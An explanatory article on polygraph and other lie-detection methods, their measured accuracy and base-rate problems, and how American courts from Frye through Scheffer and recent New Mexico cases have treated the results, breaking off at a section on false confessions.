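# Lie-detection technology and how institutions have used it

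## How lie detectors work and how their accuracy is measured

Lie detection technology consists of instruments and procedures people use to try to judge from someone's body, voice, face or brain whether that person is lying. The best known is the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse while a person answers questions. John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, invented the modern version a little over a century ago, inspired by the work of the psychologist William Marston. Police forces now use polygraphs on suspects, and security agencies use them on applicants and staff. The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of examiners, has more than 2,800 members in 58 countries, according to *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021). Since the polygraph, inventors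 have offered voice analysers, brain scans, brain-wave tests and face-reading software for the same purpose, and researchers have begun to build lie detectors for the statements of AI models.

To evaluate any of these tools, one has to ask what it measures, how that relates to lying, and how often its verdict is wrong. Researchers have asked these questions about the polygraph for far longer than about any other tool, so most of the vocabulary comes from polygraph research.

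### What a polygraph records, and why

The person being tested wears bands around the body that measure breathing, a cuff on the arm that measures blood pressure and pulse, and electrodes on the fingers that measure the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweat. The instrument plots these measurements as lines on a chart.

Examiners infer lies from the polygraph's lines and do not claim that any line shows a lie directly. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the reasoning as a series of steps. In this reasoning, lying causes a state of mind, which Marston in 1917 took to be fear and later writers have described as excitement or inner conflict. That state arouses the body, and the sensors record the arousal. The examiner then converts the lines into a score and infers a lie from it.

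The inference from bodily arousal to lying is weak at each step. People's bodies show arousal differently, so examiners compare a person's reactions only with that person's other reactions. Nobody has shown that lying has the same psychological significance for everyone. Many truthful people also show arousal, because stress, guilt, anger, excitement or worry about the test can cause it. A theory from 1961 links the reaction more closely to lying. According to it, a lie produces an unusually large response because the habit of answering truthfully conflicts with the wish to deny. But experimenters have recorded the same responses in people who said nothing, and a truthful person who expects a false accusation also feels conflict. The Center for Inquiry (2005), a sceptics' organisation, concludes that no bodily response is unique to lying.

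A single reaction therefore means very little by itself, and the result depends on what the examiner compares it with. The earliest format compared reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to neutral questions such as "Is today Friday?" But an innocent person may well react more to an accusation than to a neutral question. In 1947 the examiner John Reid showed that adding questions meant to unsettle truthful people as well could reduce the number of innocent people who failed. All modern comparison question tests developed from that idea.

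### A comparison question test, step by step

The comparison question test is the most common polygraph method in the world. Examiners infer that a person is lying when he or she reacts more strongly to questions about the offence than to other uncomfortable questions.

A polygraph test starts with an interview, which lasts from half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about the person's health, and goes through the questions so that both understand the wording the same way. The examiner also gathers material for the uncomfortable questions. Many examiners add a demonstration in which the person picks a card or a number, puts on the sensors and denies having picked it, and the examiner then names the right one. The demonstration is mainly meant to convince the person that the machine works, and examiners sometimes use a trick to do this.

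Then come the charts. Suppose cash has disappeared from an office safe. A simple set of questions could look like this.

| Question | Kind | Who should react more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Is today Tuesday? | Irrelevant | Nobody; it absorbs the jolt of the first question |
| Before you worked here, did you ever take something that was not yours? | Comparison | An innocent person |
| Did you take the cash from the safe? | Relevant | The thief |
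| Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you? | Comparison | An innocent person |
| Did you help anyone take that cash? | Relevant | The thief |
| Have you ever broken a rule and hidden it? | Comparison | An innocent person |
| Do you know where that cash is now? | Relevant | The thief |

In the "probable-lie" version, the examiner steers the person towards answering no to the comparison questions, assuming that almost everyone who says no is lying or at least unsure. In the "directed-lie" version, the examiner tells the person to answer no to a question that anyone would answer yes to if they were being honest. The examiner goes through the list of questions several times, pausing after each answer.

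Some examiners still judge the charts by eye, while others score them. In the usual scoring system, the examiner compares the reactions to a relevant question and a comparison question on each type of sensor and assigns a number from −3 to +3. A negative number means the relevant question drew the larger response. With three relevant questions, three types of sensor and three runs through the questions, the examiner adds up 27 numbers. A total below one preset cut-off counts as deceptive, a total above another counts as truthful, and anything in between is inconclusive.

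The last part is another interview. If the chart shows a reaction to a relevant question, the examiner typically says that the person seems to have a problem in that area and asks for an explanation. Sometimes the person has misunderstood the question, and the examiner rewords it and tests it again. The interview can also become an interrogation.

The method assumes that a vague question about some old misdeed will bother innocent people more than a direct accusation that puts their job or freedom at risk. Defenders argue that high stakes make the test more accurate because guilty people then fear the relevant questions more. Critics answer that high stakes frighten the falsely accused in the same way. The National Research Council found that the theory was compatible with either outcome and that there was too little data to decide between them.

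The result of a lie detector test can also depend on the examiner. The Center for Inquiry describes a staged demonstration in which several examiners tested the same group of employees, after each examiner had been given a hint that a different employee might be guilty. Each examiner found the employee named in the hint deceptive and cleared the others, and all of them said they were completely confident. The demonstration involved only a handful of examiners and doesn't provide an error rate, but it does show how strongly an examiner's expectations can influence the verdict.

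The tests described so far are specific-incident tests, which cover one known event. Agencies also use the comparison question test to screen many people about broad conduct when there is no known event. A relevant question must then be something like "Have you ever given classified information to an unauthorised person?" This closely resembles a comparison question, so the difference between the two reactions, which is all the examiner relies on, probably shrinks.

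### A concealed information test

The concealed information test drops the attempt to detect lying. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to details that only someone involved would recognise. For the theft from the safe, the examiner might put together sets like these, with the true answer in italics:

- Was the cash in a brown envelope? A biscuit tin? *A blue folder?* A cloth bag? A shoebox?
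- Was the key to the safe behind a clock? *Under a plant?* In a coat? On a hook? In a drawer?
- Did the thief leave behind a glove? A pen? A receipt? *A torch?* A scarf?

The person answers no to every item, whether innocent or guilty. Someone who was there should react most to the true item in each set because they recognize it, while an innocent person has no reason to react more to a blue folder than to a biscuit tin.

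This lets the examiner work out the test's false positive rate beforehand, which isn't possible with the comparison question test. With five equally plausible options, an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. Over six sets, the chance of doing that four or more times is about 1.7 percent. The calculation holds only if the details have stayed secret, because a witness, or a suspect who learned them from a detective or a newspaper, will recognise them too.

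The need for secrecy also limits how often the concealed information test can be used. Investigators need several details that the culprit noticed and remembered and that nobody else has learned, and Honts and colleagues argue that these conditions rarely exist. Even in Japan, the only country that uses the test widely, 80 to 100 examiners carry out about 5,000 tests a year, while police investigated 817,338 criminal acts in 2018. The existing field data also suggest that a high proportion of guilty people pass. The test doesn't work for screening, because there is no known event to ask about. The brain-wave tests that Indian police have used also look for signs of recognition.

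### Detection rate, false positive rate and accuracy index

An examiner makes a false positive error by judging a truthful person deceptive, and a false negative error by judging a deceptive person truthful. The detection rate is the share of deceptive people who fail the test, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful people who fail it. Neither rate means much alone, since an examiner who failed everybody would have a perfect detection rate.

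If the examiner lowers the cut-off so that a smaller reaction counts as deceptive, the detection rate (the share of liars who fail) and the false positive rate (the share of truthful people who fail) both rise. Statisticians plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off, and the area under the curve is the accuracy index. The index is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. It is the probability that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly, on the test's scale, than a randomly chosen truthful person.

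If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of the same width, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 can catch 83 percent of liars while failing 20 percent of truthful people, 70 percent while failing 10, or 57 percent while failing 5. Choosing among these trade-offs is a matter of policy. The index is not the percentage of verdicts that are right. For laboratory studies that met its minimum standards, the National Research Council found a median index of 0.85 for comparison question tests and 0.88 for concealed information tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

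Countermeasures, which are physical or mental actions a person takes on purpose to change a test's result, can affect all of these figures. People can deliberately alter every signal a polygraph records, and in some laboratory experiments deceptive people who used countermeasures passed. No one knows how often people pass real examinations this way, and the only evidence is anecdotal.

### Why the base rate matters

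Someone who has just read a failed test wants to know how likely it is that the person lied. The accuracy index does not answer that. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of the people tested who are in fact lying or guilty. Write s for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and p for the base rate. A share sp of everyone tested is guilty and fails, and a share f(1 − p) is innocent and fails, so the share of failed tests that are correct is

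sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 staff are thieves, and a lie-detector test is correct for 95 percent of thieves and 95 percent of honest people. About 47 of the 50 thieves will fail, but so will about 47 of the 950 honest staff. Someone who fails is therefore as likely to be honest as to be a thief, even though 95 percent of all the verdicts are correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 were thieves, fewer than one in eleven of the people who failed would be a thief. If 500 were thieves, 95 percent of the people who failed would be.

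Passes are correct much more often, at 99.7 percent. But a pass adds little to what the firm could already assume, because 95 percent of the staff were honest.

The example overstates the polygraph's accuracy. On the bell-curve assumption, a test that is right 95 percent of the time for both liars and truthful people has an accuracy index of 0.99. Honts and colleagues, who defend the polygraph, pooled the studies they collected and got a detection rate of 87.9 percent and a false positive rate of 15.7 percent. They distrust those pooled figures because the studies used different cutoffs between truthful and deceptive. At these rates, the firm would fail 44 thieves and 149 honest people, so 23 percent of those who failed would be thieves. The figures also come from tests about specific incidents, so they probably overstate accuracy in staff screening.

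In other words, about 3.4 truthful people fail for every liar who fails. In the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, this ratio grows quickly as accuracy drops. If the cut-off catches half of the guilty, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 produces about three times as many false positives per true positive as a test with an index of 0.90, and a test with an index of 0.70 produces about six times as many.

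Base rates can also favour the polygraph, a point its defenders emphasise. Around 66 percent of people charged in American state courts are convicted or plead guilty. If that is the base rate, then on the estimates of Honts and colleagues a failed test raises the probability of guilt from 66 percent to about 90, and a passed test raises the probability of innocence from 34 percent to about 81. A pass is therefore the more informative result among people already charged with a crime, whereas an employer testing a large group of mostly honest employees learns almost nothing from a pass.

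### The dispute over accuracy, and the problem of ground truth

The accuracy of the comparison question test is disputed. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, whose members would soon be required to use methods with published support, appointed a committee to review the evidence. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, combined 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations and found that 86.9 percent of decisions were correct, with a margin of error from 79.8 to 94.0 percent. Accuracy was 89.0 percent for methods that treat all the relevant questions as one issue and 85.0 percent for methods that treat each question separately.

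Those percentages leave out inconclusive results, which made up 12.8 percent of tests. When these are included, the test gave the right answer about three times in four. The committee acknowledged that it could not show that every technique identifies truthful people better than chance. It also excluded two proprietary methods, both with reported accuracy above 99 percent, from the combined figure as outliers. In a study of one of them with only 12 participants, the researchers reported perfect accuracy after dropping a truthful person who had falsely confessed.

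Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed studies published since the 2003 National Research Council report and concluded that the quality of the research had barely changed. They judged that the technique's scientific basis is weak, that the profession's claims of 90 percent accuracy or better are unfounded, and that the test performs better than chance but has an unknown error rate.

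The claim that a lie detector's error rate is unknown is more damaging than the claim that it is high. It depends on the difficulty of getting ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the person lied, which researchers need to score a test. They have it in the laboratory, where they tell some volunteers to commit a mock theft and lie about it, but these volunteers have little to lose, and nobody is sure how higher stakes affect accuracy. In real cases the stakes are genuine, but researchers usually lack ground truth and have mostly used confessions in its place.

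Confessions are not independent of the polygraph test, because examiners interrogate people who fail it. Iacono showed this with a thought experiment in 1991, and the 2019 review used it again. In a version with round numbers, there are 200 thefts, each with two suspects, one of them guilty. The examiner tests the suspects one at a time, in random order, and stops to interrogate the first who fails. If the polygraph's results are no better than coin tosses, the examiner will run 300 tests and get 150 wrong. If two in five of the guilty people who fail then confess, and no innocent person does, there will be 30 confessions. Ten of them will also clear an innocent suspect who had already passed the test. A researcher who later searches the files for cases where the truth is known will find 40 charts, all correct.

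Studies that use confessions to check polygraph results miss many of the test's errors. A guilty person who passes faces no interrogation and does not confess. An innocent person who fails has nothing to confess, and the case stays open. If an innocent person does confess after failing, the error is recorded as a success. Real investigations are messier than this, and nobody thinks the polygraph performs no better than chance, but the bias makes the test look more accurate than it is. Gougler and colleagues acknowledge the problem. One study in their collection relied on confessions alone and reported near-perfect accuracy.

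The American Polygraph Association's journal published *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019) in the polygraph's defense, and Honts and colleagues object that a thought experiment shows what could happen and is not evidence of what does. They also tested several of the critics' claims on 138 datasets. They measured the correlation between truth and verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement and an inconclusive result counts as halfway between the two verdicts. The correlation was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. Accuracy rose steadily as the people tested had more at stake, and it was slightly higher in studies from peer-reviewed journals than in the rest. Honts and colleagues argue from these results that laboratory studies give a conservative estimate of accuracy rather than an exaggerated one.

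The central issue is the gap between 0.64 and 0.76, which Honts and colleagues attribute to motivation. The same gap would also be expected if confessions filter the errors out of field studies. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because almost every field study relied on confessions to establish who was lying. Honts and colleagues themselves call the sameness of the field methods disturbing. Their best counter-evidence is two studies that avoided confessions by using pairs of examinees and calculating the accuracy. These gave 0.72 and 0.80, no worse than the other field studies. This evidence favours the polygraph, but it comes from only two studies, and critics dispute the method. Handler, who sat on the 2011 committee and co-wrote the 2021 analysis, also has a commercial interest, since he works for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology.

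### How well people do without a machine

An imperfect test may still be better than the usual alternative, which is somebody's impression. On average, people judge correctly whether someone is lying about 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Police officers and other professionals do no better, though they tend to suspect a lie while ordinary people tend to believe what they hear. *Lie Detection*, a review in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people improve when they systematically analyse what someone says, and that physiological and brain-based methods are also more accurate than watching someone's manner. All of these methods still fall well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

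Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a comparison question test about a specific incident is more informative than a detective's hunch. The risk is that a judge or manager who knows to discount a hunch may not think to discount the test's results.

### Validity and utility

Many examiners would say that accuracy is irrelevant. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 polygraph tests, says in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* that "the polygraph does not detect lies" and that it works best at getting people to confess or disclose information. He says more people have confessed to him before he attached the sensors than after.

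A lie detector is valid if it measures lying, and it has utility if using it brings benefits, such as admissions, even if it is not valid. A confession made at the sight of the machine shows that the examination is useful, but not that it is valid, because no charts have been recorded. The National Research Council compares the polygraph with older rituals, such as placing a wafer on a suspect's tongue, which also drew out confessions because the suspects believed in them. It accepts that examiners have obtained admissions of serious crimes that background checks had missed and other evidence later confirmed. Those admissions could have come from the interviewer's skill or from the person's fear of the machine.

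Researchers could test whether admissions depend on the charts themselves or only on people's belief that the machine works. The committee sketched an experiment in which some people would take an ordinary test and others would take an identical one, except that the examiner would see the chart of somebody in the next room. If both groups made the same number of admissions, the charts would have contributed nothing. The committee found no such experiment in the literature on real-life testing. This matters because a benefit that depends on belief is weakest against the people a security agency most wants to catch, such as a trained spy who knows what the machine cannot do.

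## Frye v. United States and the polygraph in American courts

American judges had to rule on lie tests long before anyone had properly measured their accuracy. In Frye v. United States (1923), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., excluded one from a murder case because it lacked general scientific acceptance. That requirement, set out in a single sentence, has kept most polygraph results from juries ever since. For seventy years it was also the usual American standard for all new scientific evidence.

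### James Frye's confession

In November 1920 someone shot and killed Robert Brown, a prominent Black physician in Washington who ran an insurance company. His family offered a $1,000 reward. The following August the police arrested James Frye over a robbery, and he confessed to the killing. Frye said he had offered Brown his pistol as security for a dollar he owed on a prescription. According to Frye, Brown refused it and knocked him down, and he fired from the floor.

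Frye then took the confession back, as Lepore (2015) recounts in *On Evidence*, which reconstructs the case from court records and letters. He now said that a detective and a man named John Francis had talked him into confessing by telling him that the police would drop the robbery charge, that the murder charge would collapse because he had an alibi, and that he would get part of the reward. But one alibi witness was on her deathbed by the time of the trial and the other never testified, so his lawyers set out to prove that the confession was a lie. Both lawyers were taking an evening course in legal psychology from William Marston, and on 10 June 1922 they took him to the jail to test Frye.

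Marston's test was much simpler than a modern polygraph examination. He wrapped a cuff around the arm, took the blood pressure about five times a minute with a stethoscope, and drew a curve through the readings. He reasoned that telling the truth takes no effort, but that a liar's struggle to control the fear of being caught raises blood pressure. He expected a nervous but truthful person's pressure to start high and then settle, and a liar's to climb as the questions got closer to the crime. Frye later recalled that Marston began with unrelated questions and then suddenly went into every detail of the case. Marston concluded that the retraction was true.

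At the trial in July, Marston took the stand, but Chief Justice Walter McCoy stopped him before he could testify. McCoy gave two reasons that American courts have repeated in various forms since. First, judging truthfulness was the jury's job, and what mattered was whether Frye told the truth in court, not in a jail cell a month earlier. Second, the science was not ready. He said courts would accept such a device once its results were common knowledge, as the telephone's were. McCoy admitted that he had spent less than five minutes on Marston's publications and planned to read them after his vacation. His criticism of them was still fair. Lepore points out that Marston had handpicked the criminal cases in his main study and had no control group.

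The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder in under an hour, and McCoy sentenced him to life. Marston later claimed that the test had saved Frye from execution because the jurors knew about it. Lepore thinks they instead believed that the gun had gone off by accident. Frye spent about eighteen years in prison and applied repeatedly for a pardon, blaming racial prejudice for his conviction, but never received one. Nobody knows whether Marston was right about him. James Starrs, the law professor who dug up the trial records in 1982, thought Frye was probably guilty, which would make Marston's result a false negative.

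### How a 669-word opinion became a general rule

Frye's lawyers appealed, and in December 1923 Justice Van Orsdel upheld the conviction in a 669-word opinion, *Frye v. United States*. He wrote that courts would go a long way in admitting expert testimony drawn from a well-recognised scientific principle, but that the principle must "have gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." He found that Marston's test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. Van Orsdel cited no scientific work or earlier case to support this standard, and he did not explain why judges should ask about acceptance rather than accuracy.

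Lepore suggests that the ruling may have been brief because the judges wanted to write as little as possible about Marston. Federal agents had arrested him for fraud in March 1923, over the finances of a fabric company he had founded, and newspapers had reported the arrest. Prosecutors did not drop the charges until a month after the ruling. This explanation is conjecture, since none of the judges said why they wrote so little.

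The ruling was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A few years later, the legal scholar C.T. McCormick asked 88 members of the American Psychological Association whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and juries to consider. Of the 38 who answered, 18 said yes, 13 said no and 7 were doubtful.

Van Orsdel's sentence does not mention lying, so judges could apply it to any new technique. They also did not have to evaluate the science themselves, only find out whether specialists accepted it. By the 1980s courts had cited *Frye* hundreds of times, and the Kansas Supreme Court observed that practically every American court that had considered new scientific evidence had adopted its test. The test came close to banning polygraph evidence. In *United States v. DeBetham* (S.D. Cal. 1972), a defendant offered polygraph results to show that he had not known about heroin in a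 car, and the government replied that all federal precedent since 1923 was against him.

### Larson, Keeler and the police

The method was much more successful outside the courtroom. In 1921 Larson improved on Marston's cuff with a machine that recorded pulse, blood pressure and breathing continuously. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* describes one of the machine's first uses, a search for a shoplifter among 38 students from one dormitory. Larson alternated questions about the theft with neutral ones, and the woman he identified later confessed.

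Leonarde Keeler, who had worked with Larson while still in high school, built a portable polygraph in 1926 and later made it measure sweat as well. He introduced the card demonstration that many examiners still perform before a test, and used a marked deck so that it never failed. Police forces across the country adopted the polygraph in the 1930s and 1940s, and by 1948 Keeler was offering police and military personnel a six-week polygraph course. The FBI held back for some time because a test had pointed to the wrong suspect in a Florida kidnapping.

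Larson lost faith in the technique. Around the time of Frye's trial, he was already writing to Marston about people who had lied with no appreciable change in blood pressure, according to *Frye's Backstory* (2014). He opposed using results in court without supporting evidence, and he eventually called the lie detector, as used in many places, "nothing more than a psychological third degree."

Detectives could get confessions without knowing how accurate the polygraph was, so police use gave nobody much reason to find out. For decades, most of the research on accuracy came from polygraph specialists, many of them trained only in law and police work, who usually reported figures of 90 to 95 percent. The words "particular field" in Van Orsdel's sentence therefore mattered a great deal, because polygraph examiners accepted the polygraph. He instead named physiologists and psychologists as the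 relevant authorities, and they had no professional stake in whether it was accepted.

### The Daubert standard

In 1975 Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 702 lets a qualified expert testify if specialised knowledge will help the jury, but does not mention general acceptance. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court held that the new rules had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Trial judges now had to decide whether an expert's method was reliable. General acceptance in the field became one of several factors they consider, along with whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether standards control its use.

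This removed an automatic bar to polygraph evidence but made it only slightly easier to admit. Federal appeals courts in the South and West left the decision to trial judges, while another reaffirmed its complete ban. Judges have since applied the same standard to newer devices. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, for example, Stranch (2012) used it to exclude a brain-scan lie test. Many states kept the Frye test. Lepore counted fifteen in 2015, along with the District of Columbia, whose highest court abandoned the test the following year in *Motorola Inc. v. Murray*.

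### United States v. Scheffer

Edward Scheffer, an airman stationed in California, volunteered to inform undercover on drug users and dealers for the Air Force, which told him it would occasionally ask him to take drug and polygraph tests. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample. Three days later, before the result was known, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test and asked whether he had used illegal drugs since joining. Scheffer said no, and the examiner saw no sign of deception. The urine test later came back positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had never knowingly taken the drug and tried to introduce the polygraph result as evidence.

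Military Rule of Evidence 707 kept Scheffer's polygraph results out of his court-martial. It bars polygraph results, the examiner's opinion, and any mention that someone took, offered to take or refused a test. The president issued the rule in 1991, after a military appeals court ruled that accused service members could try to introduce favourable results. The court-martial convicted Scheffer of the drug charge, being absent without leave and writing bad cheques, and sentenced him to 30 months' confinement. A military appeals court then held, by three votes to two, that a blanket ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

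The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Thomas (1998), in *United States v. Scheffer*, wrote that a rule may exclude a defendant's evidence unless the rule is arbitrary or out of proportion to its purpose. He gave several reasons why the ban met that standard, but his colleagues did not support all of them.

| Reason for upholding the ban | Justices in support |
|---|---|
| Experts do not agree that polygraph evidence is reliable | 8 |
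| The jury, not an expert, should judge whether a witness is truthful | 4 |
| Arguments about the test would distract from the question of guilt | 4 |
| Scheffer could still testify and present facts, so the ban did not seriously damage his defence | 8 |

Justice Kennedy, writing for the other four justices in the majority, doubted that a complete ban was wise and said the argument about the jury demeaned jurors. Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, also rejected that argument, so five of the nine justices opposed it.

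Stevens also noted that the Defense Department had carried out more than 400,000 polygraph examinations between 1981 and 1997 and trained examiners at its own institute. In his view, the government could hardly attack a procedure that it had developed and relied on itself. Thomas replied that agencies mostly used the polygraph to screen staff, where the consequences were less severe than in a criminal trial. His reply makes sense as a point about standards of proof, because an agency may turn down an applicant on mere suspicion but a court may not convict anyone on that basis. It does not answer the point about accuracy, because screening is the use with the least evidence behind it.

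Scheffer, however, was the defendant, and he needed only a reasonable doubt to be acquitted. By the pooled error rates that Honts and colleagues calculated, truthful people pass about seven times as often as liars. A court member who gave Scheffer's story a 5 percent chance before hearing about the test should have given it about 27 percent afterwards. That falls far short of showing he was innocent, but some people would call it a reasonable doubt. The real effect was probably smaller, because those rates come from tests about specific incidents and Scheffer's question covered his whole time in the Air Force.

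Stevens went further and argued that passed tests are more trustworthy than failed ones, because the polygraph more often fails truthful people than it passes liars. That doesn't follow, because the reliability of each result also depends on how many of the people tested are guilty. If two in three are, roughly the share among people charged in state courts, a failed test is more likely to be correct than a passed one.

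### Where courts still admit the results

The Supreme Court decided only that a ban on polygraph evidence was permissible, so each jurisdiction can choose its own rule. New Mexico is the only state that generally admits polygraph results over the other side's objection. Its supreme court at first excluded them even when both sides agreed to admit them, then allowed them only by agreement. In 1975 it dropped that requirement as "mechanistic" and inconsistent with due process, according to a note on *N.M. R. Evid. 11-402* in the New Mexico Rules of Evidence. The change caused enough trouble that in 1983 the court adopted a special rule, 11-707, and warned that it might ban polygraph testimony altogether if the rule did not help.

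New Mexico's polygraph rule, *N.M. R. Evid. 11-707* (1983), requires the examiner to have at least five years' experience or equivalent training, score the charts numerically, and record the whole session, including the interviews. The side offering the result must give notice 30 days before the trial, hand over the charts and recordings, and list every other polygraph test the person has taken in the case. Without that list, a guilty defendant could keep taking tests and report only a pass. If a liar has a 12 percent chance of passing each time, and the tests are independent, five attempts give a nearly even chance of at least one pass. The judge decides on admission without the jury present. Nobody can force a witness to take a test, but a witness who refuses a second test ordered at the other side's request loses the right to use the first.

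New Mexico's supreme court reconsidered polygraph evidence in 2004. At its request, a trial judge had held a seven-day hearing and found the polygraph too unreliable under the state's version of Daubert. In *Lee v. Martinez*, Justice Minzner (2004) rejected that finding. She wrote that the technique could be tested, that studies of it had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that its accuracy was well above chance. Any remaining doubts could be addressed in cross-examination. The state had objected that nobody knows the base rate of truthfulness among people who take the test. Minzner answered that even if only 10 percent of them were truthful, passing a 90 percent accurate test would raise the chance that a person was truthful to 50 percent, and that evidence that shifts the odds that much is relevant.

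Minzner's answer on base rates is sound, but the error rate is a harder problem. Minzner relied on accuracy figures from the National Research Council, which had warned that such figures probably overstate accuracy in practice. A lawyer cross-examining a polygraph examiner can tell jurors that the error rate is uncertain, but not what it is.

Elsewhere, polygraph results mainly get into court when the parties agree to admit them, usually before the test. *Frye's Backstory* reported in 2014 that 29 states excluded results in all circumstances and 15 admitted them by agreement. About a decade earlier, *Invention & Technology* had put the number admitting them by agreement at 35, but Thomas had written in 1998 that most states excluded the evidence completely, which fits the 2014 count better. Judges can also consider results in some hearings without a jury. The Federal Rules of Evidence, except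 those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing, bail or probation revocation, so Rule 702 does not keep polygraph reports out there.

Agreeing to admit a polygraph result as evidence can badly hurt an innocent person. In 1978 prosecutors in Ohio had little hard evidence against Floyd Fay, a murder suspect, and offered him a polygraph test on the condition that they could use the result in court. Fay was innocent and confident he would pass, but he failed. A court convicted him, and he served three years of a life sentence before the real killers were found.

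### Charging decisions, and the law in 2025 and 2026

The rules of evidence do not restrict what a prosecutor does with a polygraph result before trial. Prosecutors can drop a case if the suspect passes or continue it if the suspect fails, without asking a judge. A suspect who agrees in advance that the result can be shown to the jury, and then fails, has a strong reason to accept a plea bargain. There is rarely a public record of these decisions, so it is hard to know how often a polygraph changes them.

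In a recent New Mexico case, a one-year-old boy died of head injuries in 2020, and his stepfather, Jacoby Stevens, told the police that the boy had fallen off a rocking horse. Stevens agreed to a polygraph test because he hoped it would rule him out. The FBI agent who gave the test concluded that he was not telling the truth. The agent then questioned him and said that the doctors did not think such a fall could have caused the injuries. Stevens gave new accounts that included a fall from a high chair and shaking the child, and the state charged him with child abuse resulting in death. The doctors' findings also pointed to him, so he might have faced the same charge without the test, but the prosecution planned to rely at trial on what he said after it.

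The trial judge excluded Stevens's later statements because the FBI had not recorded the test and would not release copies of the charts. The state's court of appeals reversed the decision in May 2025. Judge Yohalem (2025), in *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens*, held that Rule 11-707's requirements for recordings and charts apply only when someone wants the jury to hear the examiner's opinion, so police who use the polygraph purely as an investigative tool don't have to meet them. New Mexico has the most detailed safeguards of any state for polygraph evidence, but a suspect there gets the least protection when the jury never hears about the test.

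New Mexico's rule on polygraph results remains in force, and *Scheffer* still allows other jurisdictions to ban them. Federal Rule 702 became slightly stricter in December 2023, when its text began requiring the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions, including the use of reliable methods.

### Whether the reasons would survive an accurate test

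If unreliability alone justified exclusion, courts would also have to exclude much other evidence, including the eyewitness testimony they routinely admit. Justice Stevens's dissent in *Scheffer* cites a 1978 experiment with 20 groups of four volunteers, in which one member of each group had committed a mock crime. Leaving out inconclusive results, the polygraph examiner picked the right person 95 percent of the time, a handwriting expert 94 percent, and an eyewitness 64 percent. The comparison favors the polygraph, though, because an examiner who knows that exactly one of four people is guilty can choose the one with the strongest reaction. A jury considers one defendant and does not know whether anyone is lying. Eyewitnesses also describe the event itself, whereas an examiner only gives an opinion about someone else's description.

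Uncertainty about the error rate is a better reason for exclusion than the error rate itself. Jurors can discount a witness who is right 80 percent of the time, but they can't do this sensibly if experts disagree about whether the figure is 60 or 90. An accurate test with good field evidence would remove this reason, and the Frye and Daubert standards would both then favour admission. McCoy similarly predicted in 1922 that courts would admit lie-detector testimony once somebody had demonstrated an infallible instrument.

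Only four justices in *Scheffer* endorsed the worry that arguments about the test will take over the trial, but New Mexico's experience gives it some support. The trial court in the Jacoby Stevens case held six hearings over eight months about a test whose result the prosecution did not plan to show the jury. In another case (New Mexico Court of Appeals, 2021), lawyers for both sides questioned potential jurors about their opinions of the polygraph. Better technology would shorten these disputes, though lawyers would still argue about whether the examiner had used it properly.

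The argument about the jury is weak as a claim about accuracy, because people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Frye's lawyer made the same point to McCoy. There is also no good evidence that jurors defer to the machine. A 1980 study that Stevens cites found that jurors weighed polygraph evidence along with everything else, and that expert testimony about the polygraph's limits eliminated the effect of that evidence on them.

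A highly accurate test would strengthen the argument about the jury, because jurors would have good reason to defer to the test and would do little judging of credibility themselves. The law professor Zechariah Chafee wrote in 1922 that adopting such tests would probably mean abandoning the jury system. But the argument would also be harder to accept, because excluding an accurate test would mean convicting some people it could have cleared. Thomas argued that fingerprints and DNA, unlike lie tests, give jurors information about something they can't judge for themselves. If a machine were right 99 percent of the time and jurors 54 percent, truthfulness would also be something jurors can't judge for themselves.

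Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether witnesses believed what they were saying, so jurors would still have to decide whether the testimony was accurate. An honest witness who identified the wrong man would pass the test.

The more lasting objection is that if jurors trusted a test completely, a defendant who refused it would look guilty, and the right to stay silent would protect defendants much less. McCoy told Frye's lawyers that if there was any science in the test, the court would have to apply it to every witness. Rule 707 stops a court-martial from hearing that the accused refused a test, and that protection would matter more if the test worked.

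## Police interrogation and false confessions after failed tests

As in the Jacoby Stevens case, a court may exclude a lie-detector result but still admit what the suspect said after hearing it. The prosecution can usually present such a confession to the jury, however inaccurate the machine. A defendant who wants to explain why he confessed may then have to tell the jury that he failed a lie test.

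Nobody knows how often innocent people confess this way. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, report that 13 percent of the more than 3,600 people in an American registry of exonerations had confessed, as had 23 percent of those exonerated in homicide cases. These are shares of known wrongful convictions, not of all confessions. Psychologists distinguish "compliant" false confessors, who give in to escape the pressure but know they are innocent, from "internalized" ones, who come to believe they did it.

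### Jeffrey Deskovic

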